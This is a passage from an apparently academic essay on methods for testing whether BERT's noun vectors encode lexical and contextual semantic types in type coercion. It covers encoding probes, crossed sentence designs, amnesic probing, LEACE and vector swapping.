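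Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use an "encoding probe", which predicts a vector from a list of labels and other features, whereas an ordinary probe predicts a label from a vector. They then measure how much worse the prediction becomes when they remove some of these features.

The prediction uses ridge regression. If fᵢ is the list of features for occurrence i and vᵢ is BERT's vector, the method finds the weights W and constants b that minimise:

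Σ ‖vᵢ − W fᵢ − b‖² + α‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents in the training data, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Shen and colleagues then test the predictions on new data and compute the unexplained variance:

unexplained variance = squared error of the predictions / total squared variation of the vectors

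A value of 0 means that the features predict the vectors perfectly, while 1 means that they do no better than the average vector. In an invented example, the value is 0.60 with all features, 0.75 without the lexical ones and 0.65 without the syntactic ones. The lexical features then contribute 0.15 and the syntactic ones 0.05, each on top of all the other features. Both contributions are on the same scale, unlike the accuracies of two ordinary probes for different tasks.

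A feature can be easy for a probe to detect and still account for little of the vector. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but removing the phonetic features hurt the reconstruction more than removing the speaker's identity did.

Shen and colleagues took around 180,000 BERT vectors of word pieces from the text of audiobooks and predicted them from lexical and syntactic features. The lexical features were fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. The syntactic features included the word's part of speech, grammatical relation and position in the sentence. Removing the lexical features increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic ones did, but removing either set made the predictions worse, so each contributed something independently.

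The ranking partly reflects how the researchers represented the features. Each fastText vector had 100 numbers, and a longer vector can explain more. When Shen and colleagues compressed the vectors to 25 numbers for one of the speech models, the lexical contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. They therefore advise caution about such rankings.

A similar problem affects the independence of syntax, because a fastText vector is an imperfect stand-in for word identity. A linear classifier could predict a word's part of speech from it only 63% of the time, and always guessing the word's most common part of speech would presumably do much better. Some of the syntactic contribution might therefore be information about the word that fastText did not supply. A study of noun types could avoid this by giving each noun its own feature, set to 1 for that noun and 0 for all others.

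With such features, the encoding probe can separate contextual type from the noun. The features for "soup" are the same in "cook the soup" and "finish the soup", so they can predict only what the vectors for "soup" have in common. If adding the contextual type improves predictions for new sentences, the noun's vector must vary with the context in a way related to that type. Other properties of the verb could still explain the improvement, since "cook" and "finish" differ in more than the types they require.

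The same method cannot separate lexical type from the noun. Each single-type noun has exactly one type, so the feature for food is just the sum of the features for all the food nouns:

food = pizza + soup + rice + …

The probe can make the same predictions without the food feature by adding a constant to the weight of every food noun, so removing the lexical type takes away no information. The unexplained variance may change slightly, but only because one shared weight is penalized less than many separate ones.

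Removing the noun features and keeping the type doesn't help much. The type would then explain some of the variance, but so would any grouping of the nouns, since each group has its own average vector. One could check whether the real types explain more than random groups of the same sizes. If they do, that would show that foods, for example, resemble one another more than arbitrary nouns do. This would be a useful finding about similarities between words, but testing whether the resemblance extends to new foods would still require held-out nouns.

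### A crossed set of sentences

All of these methods work better if the two types vary independently. In Chen and Yavaş's sentences they nearly always agree, so even a contextual type that BERT represented strongly would add little once the noun was known. The obvious solution is to combine every noun with every verb. The smallest version has two of each:

| | "soup" (a food) | "meeting" (an activity) |
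|---|---|---|
| "cook" (requires a food) | matching | anomalous |
| "finish" (requires an activity) | coercion | matching |

Not all four combinations are usable, because "Ann cooked the meeting" is nonsense. People can easily think of an activity that involves soup, but no obvious food involves a meeting. If all four were usable, knowing the noun would not help predict the contextual type, nor would knowing the verb help predict the lexical type.

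Activity nouns never appear in a food context, so a noun's own type is correlated with the type its context requires. If the other three combinations of noun type and contextual type are equally common, the correlation is 0.5, and a probe that always predicts the noun's own type gets the contextual type right two thirds of the time. It would be right half the time if all four combinations were equally common. A probe could also learn that "meeting" always goes with "activity" and use the context only for food nouns.

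One could keep "cook the meeting" anyway. BERT will compute vectors for nonsense, and Papadimitriou and colleagues learned a good deal from sentences in which onions chop chefs. "Cook" also still requires a food, even when its object isn't one. But the vector for "meeting" might then reflect how strange the sentence is, and a probe trained on many such sentences could learn to use strangeness as a clue. It would be safer to leave these sentences out of the training data and use them as an extra test. A failure on this test would be hard to interpret, but it would be impressive if the probe predicted "food" as the contextual type of "meeting", because no activity noun would have had that label in the training data.

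A second option is to replace "cook" with a verb that accepts almost anything:

- "Ann described the soup" and "Ann described the meeting"
- "Ann finished the soup" and "Ann finished the meeting"

All four sentences are acceptable, and each noun appears equally often with each verb. The contextual probe's question changes from "food or activity?" to "does the context require an activity?", which is still the relevant question for "I finished the pizza". The comparison needs several different neutral verbs, such as "mention", "remember" and "like", because if "describe" were the only one, the probe might learn to recognise verbs of communication.

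One can also look for two types that allow coercion in both directions. People and places seem to work:

- "We phoned the dentist" and "We phoned the stadium"
- "We drove to the dentist" and "We drove to the stadium"

Phoning a stadium means phoning someone who works there, and driving to the dentist means driving to the dentist's surgery. Combining both verbs with both nouns gives a complete grid in which half of the sentences are mismatches. However, one could argue that "phone" simply accepts places as objects. These cases are also more like "the stadium roared" than "finish the pizza", so the results might not apply to phrases like "finish the soup".

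Finally, one can accept the gap and make only the comparisons it allows. "Cook the soup" and "finish the soup" have the same noun but different contextual types. "Finish the soup" and "finish the meeting" have the same verb but different lexical types. One probe can be trained on each kind of pair, using many more nouns and verbs of the same kinds, so that one type varies while the other stays constant. This doesn't show whether context affects activity nouns in the same way as food nouns, but the neutral verbs could help answer that.

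The neutral verbs seem the best basis for a main experiment because they keep the sentences natural and close to the original question. The grid of people and places would then show whether the result extends to another kind of mismatch.

### Holding out verbs as well as nouns

A crossed set prevents a probe from inferring the contextual type from the noun, but the probe can still infer it from traces of a verb seen in training. The test therefore needs held-out verbs for contextual type, just as it needs held-out nouns for lexical type.

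In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT's vectors for pairs of words to predict whether one word names a category that includes the other, as "building" includes "skyscraper". The specific words, such as "skyscraper", were always new in the test. The probe scored 92.8% when the category words had appeared in training, but only 58.5% when they were new as well, where guessing would give 50%. It had evidently learned much more about particular categories than about the relation in general, which a test that held out only the specific words would not have shown.

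With 40 nouns and 20 verbs, there are 800 combinations. Training on half of the nouns and half of the verbs uses 200 of them and leaves three sets of 200 for testing:

- new nouns with known verbs
- known nouns with new verbs
- new nouns with new verbs

Repeating this with different splits would let every word appear in the test data. Finding enough verbs would be hard. Half of the 20 should require an activity but also allow a food, and English has few besides "begin", "start", "finish", "continue" and "enjoy". With only five such verbs in each test, failing on one of them would lower accuracy on activity contexts by a fifth. Prepositions could help. "During the soup" and "after the soup" also require an event, and a probe trained only on verbs would be unlikely to recognise "during" as a familiar word.

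Two baselines would make the scores easier to interpret. The noun-only baseline is a probe trained on BERT's input vector for the noun. In a complete grid it should score 50% on contextual type, and a higher score would mean the data are unbalanced. It may do well on the lexical type of new nouns, because the static vectors for many foods are already close together. That would not be a problem, since lexical type is supposed to come from the noun.

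The verb-only baseline is a probe trained on the verb's input vector. It should be almost perfect on verbs seen in training. Its score on new verbs is more informative, because "start" resembles "finish" and the probe may generalise from one to the other. If a probe trained on the noun vector scores no higher on new verbs, the noun vector may contain only weak information about the verb's identity. Conditional probing can check this directly, with the verb's input vector as the baseline B and new verbs in the test set.

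For each kind of information the noun vector might contain, the table shows the expected results when two noun types are crossed with two context types.

| Information in the noun vector | Lexical type, new nouns | Contextual type, known verbs | Contextual type, new verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which noun it is, and nothing shared between nouns | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lexical type | High | 50% | 50% |
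| Lexical type and which verb it follows | High | High | 50% |
| Lexical and contextual type | High | High | High |

Real results would be less tidy. A probe might score 70% on new verbs because it succeeds with "start" and fails with "enjoy", so the scores for individual verbs would matter as much as the average. A noun vector that contains the verb's general meaning could also produce a result much like the one in the last row. If noun vectors after "finish", "start" and "during" all share a property that other contexts lack, that property could reasonably be called a contextual type. But if the property is only that the neighbouring word has to do with time, sentences like "Ann timed the soup" would produce it too. Including verbs like "time" among the neutral ones would help separate the two explanations.

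The coercion sentences should be scored separately. A lexical probe could be right about "soup" after "describe" but wrong after "finish", which would fit the theories in which the noun itself changes type. If the lexical probe stayed accurate after "finish", and the contextual probe also predicted "activity" for the same sentences with new nouns and verbs, the vector for "soup" would contain both types.

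## Removing type information to see whether BERT uses it

Even if the vector for "soup" after "finish" contains both types, BERT may use only one of them. Some of the information that the vector receives from other words may not affect any later step.

One way to test whether BERT uses type information is to remove it and see whether BERT's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this for grammatical properties such as part of speech. If BERT uses a property to predict words, removing that property should make its predictions worse.

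### Deleting what a linear probe can read

They used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), mainly to remove gender bias from vectors. For a label with two values, a linear probe computes w · v + b, so only the part of v that lies along w affects its answer. The method subtracts that part:

v′ = v − [(w · v) / (w · w)] w

Now w · v′ is zero for every vector, and the probe always gives the same answer. With more than two values, the probe's weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W, and the projection becomes:

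v′ = Pv, where P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

Here I is the identity matrix and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. The result lies in the nullspace of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero. A new probe can usually still read the label from other directions, so the method repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the current vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the probe's nullspace.
3. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

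### What BERT predicted afterwards

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer and then used the model to predict the word at each position. With the word visible and the vectors intact, BERT was right 94% of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Deleted property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After random deletion |
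|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Kind of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries quite well, but deleting this information did no harm. BERT apparently does not use it at this point, though it may in earlier layers.

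Probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of deletion (p = 0.87), and Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy does not show that a model uses a property. The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation adds little support because, with only six properties, it would have to be nearly 0.9 to be significant. The damage in the table increases in exact order with the number of directions deleted. Deleting 738 of 768 directions ruins BERT's predictions whichever directions they are, so the comparison with random deletion matters more than the raw drop. On that comparison, the evidence that BERT uses the property is good for part of speech and weak for grammatical relations.

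In a second control, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to near or above its original level for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. Deleting the information about grammatical relations had evidently destroyed other information too.

The effect also varied by part of speech. When the researchers masked the words and deleted coarse part-of-speech information, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT replaced words like "and" and "of" with words like "rotate" and "say". Deleting semantic types might instead affect nouns most.

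### Deleting less

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to avoid most of this damage. They proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, judged by the usual training losses, exactly when every label has the same mean vector. One can therefore skip the repeated training and calculate the smallest change that makes the means equal. For two labels, their formula reduces to:

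v′ = v − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(v − m)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the two mean vectors, m is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the 768 numbers vary together. The formula removes a single direction. For part of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while nullspace projection removed 360. The two methods also gave different results for where the information matters. Deleting it did the most damage in layer 11 with LEACE but in layer 6 with nullspace projection.

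In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the original tests. The table shows word accuracy with the words visible, which was again 94% before deletion.

| Deleted property | Nullspace projection | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
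| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With nullspace projection, random deletion did more harm than the real deletion for two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether BERT uses them. With LEACE, the real deletion always did more harm than random deletion. Mean projection, a simpler method from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), gave the same pattern. BERT seems to use all three properties, but most of the original drop came from removing other information along with them. Deleting grammatical relations lowers performance by about 7 points, compared with the original drop of 87.

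### Deleting one noun type at a time

For noun types, the last layer is the wrong place to intervene. If "soup" is visible, BERT mostly just has to output "soup", and if it is masked, there is no lexical type to delete. A better test would alter the noun's vector in a middle layer, let the later layers run, and look at what BERT predicts for a masked word elsewhere:

- "Ann finished the soup in ten ___."
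- "Ann finished the soup and asked for the ___."

In the first sentence, BERT would presumably favour "minutes", which suits an activity. In the second, "recipe" is likely because soup is a food. If BERT uses both types at the noun's position and stores them separately, the results should look like this:

| Deleted from the vector for "soup" | Contextual probe | Lexical probe | "minutes" | "recipe" |
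|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual type | falls to chance | unchanged | less likely | unchanged |
| Lexical type | unchanged | falls to chance | unchanged | less likely |
| Random directions | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

New probes should be trained after the deletion and tested on held-out nouns and verbs. Their results would show whether BERT stores the lexical and contextual types separately, and BERT's predictions would show whether it uses them. If deleting the lexical type also made the contextual type unreadable, but deleting the contextual type left the lexical type readable, BERT might be storing something like "food being eaten" rather than two independent labels.

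The probes could easily separate the types even if deleting the type information leaves BERT's predictions the same. "Finished" is still in the sentence, so BERT can get "minutes" directly from the verb. Deleting the type "food" also leaves the word "soup" recognisable, and later layers may recover the type from it. Elazar and colleagues saw this kind of recovery. When they deleted coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal.

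Belrose and colleagues therefore also deleted part-of-speech information at every layer in turn, though in models other than BERT. In the smallest LLaMA model they tested, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletion left it at 0.69.

### When the two labels usually agree

A more serious problem is that deleting one type may also delete the other. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, demonstrated this with classifiers that had no reason to use the deleted concept. One of them judged whether two sentences contradict each other. Negation words such as "nobody" often accompany contradictions, so the researchers trained it only on examples that either all contained such words or all lacked them. Deleting information about negation should then have made no difference, but nullspace projection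 eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the deletion.

Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier relied on negation. Kumar and colleagues also prove that a probe may use correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, because the extra features can widen the margin between the labels.

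LEACE does not solve this problem, as a small example shows. Suppose a noun vector has just two numbers. The first is +1 for a food noun and −1 for an activity noun, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on whether the context requires a food or an activity. Both types are equally common, and the two numbers agree in 94% of sentences, roughly as in the data from Chen and Yavaş. The mean vector is then (0.88, 1) for food contexts and (−0.88, −1) for activity contexts. To make these equal, LEACE keeps only the first number minus 0.88 times the second:

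- "ate the soup": 1 − 0.88 = 0.12
- "attended the meeting": −1 + 0.88 = −0.12
- "finished the soup": 1 + 0.88 = 1.88

The deletion shrank the gap between ordinary foods and activities on the lexical number from 2 to 0.24, a difference that a little noise would hide. It was meant to remove only the contextual type, but that type is still easy to read among the food nouns, where the values are 0.12 and 1.88.

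*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some version of this is unavoidable. If two binary labels are correlated, deleting one across the whole dataset either destroys the linear signal of the other or leaves traces of the first within the groups that the other defines. The paper's remedy is to find the direction that separates the contexts among food nouns, find the same for activity nouns, and delete both. In the example, each direction involves only the second number, so the lexical type survives. Ravfogel and colleagues had similarly trained each probe on examples from a single class.

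He and colleagues tested their method on image vectors, not on BERT. In chest X-rays, they tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube without losing the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Their method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and left about as much information about the tube as LEACE did among images with the same diagnosis.

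The method needs examples of all four combinations of labels. Pairing both types of noun with both "finish" and neutral verbs such as "describe" would supply them and make the two labels uncorrelated. The 0.88 in the example would then become 0, and even ordinary LEACE would delete only the contextual number.

The sentences from BookCorpus would be much harder to use. LEACE guarantees equal means only for the vectors used to calculate the deletion, and He and colleagues show that the error on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and the dataset has 81 coercion sentences.

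### Hidden traces and artificial vectors

Even a perfect linear deletion can leave information behind. Suppose one number in the vector is 0 when the context requires a food, and +1 or −1 equally often when it requires an activity. The mean is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the number reveals the type. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of deleting gender from static word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Lee and Kondor found that probes which multiply a vector's numbers together beat linear probes by 17 to 20 points on a grammatical agreement task.

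BERT's layers are nonlinear, so they may use these traces. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a deletion method based on a nonlinear probe, but Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a label from every nonlinear classifier is infeasible without ruining the vector. So if BERT's predictions do not change after a linear deletion, that is only weak evidence that BERT does not use the type.

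A change in the predictions can mislead too, because the altered vector may be unlike anything BERT normally produces. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, examined this with sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". They intervened on the number of the subject, "boy", and used separately trained probes to measure two things. Completeness is how fully the intervention changed that number, and selectivity (in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's) is how well it preserved the number of "keys". They combined the two as:

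reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

In Canby and colleagues' tests on BERT's last layer, nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.46. A related method, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the vector towards the opposite value, from singular to plural, scored 1.00 and 0.72, giving a reliability of 0.83. Canby and colleagues suggest that deleting number does badly because no real sentence corresponds to the result. A writer can replace "boy" with "boys", but English has no version of the noun without number. Their probes had not been trained on vectors without number either, so the low score may partly reflect the test. They did not test LEACE.

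Contextual type may be easier to delete in a natural way, because unrestricted sentences lack it. After a successful deletion, the vector for "soup" in "Ann finished the soup" should resemble the one in "Ann described the soup", which researchers could check directly. No noun so clearly lacks a lexical type, though vague nouns like "thing" or invented ones like "glempkit" probably come closest.

### Swapping vectors between paired sentences

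Researchers can avoid artificial vectors by taking a real one from another sentence. This requires pairs of sentences that differ only in the property of interest. For contextual type, the test could work as follows:

1. Run BERT on "Ann described the soup in ten ___" and "Ann finished the soup in ten ___".
2. In a middle layer, replace the vector for "soup" in the first sentence with the one from the second.
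3. Let the later layers run and check whether "minutes" becomes more likely.

The noun is the same in both sentences, so its lexical type stays constant. This test also has an advantage over deletion because the receiving sentence contains "described", so no other word in it requires an activity. If "minutes" becomes more likely, the information must have come from the vector for "soup". To test lexical type, one could swap the vectors for "soup" and "meeting" after the same verb and measure the probability of "recipe".

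A full swap transfers everything in the vector, including any trace of the word "finished". One can limit this by transferring only the part that a contextual probe reads:

v′ = v + [(w · u − w · v) / (w · w)] w

Here v is the original vector, u is the vector from the other sentence, and w contains the probe's weights. The new vector gets the other sentence's score on the probe and is otherwise unchanged. If the probe were trained on verbs other than "finish", and the transfer still made "minutes" more likely without affecting "recipe", it would be hard to explain the result by a trace of one particular verb. The altered vector is not entirely natural, but its score is one that BERT produces for the same noun.

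Nobody seems to have tried deletion or swapping on coercion yet. Chen and Yavaş only compared neighbours. The earlier computational studies of types and coercion that they review used trained classifiers, word predictions or older distributional models. The closest results from BERT concern part of speech, grammatical relations and number, for which researchers have large labelled datasets.
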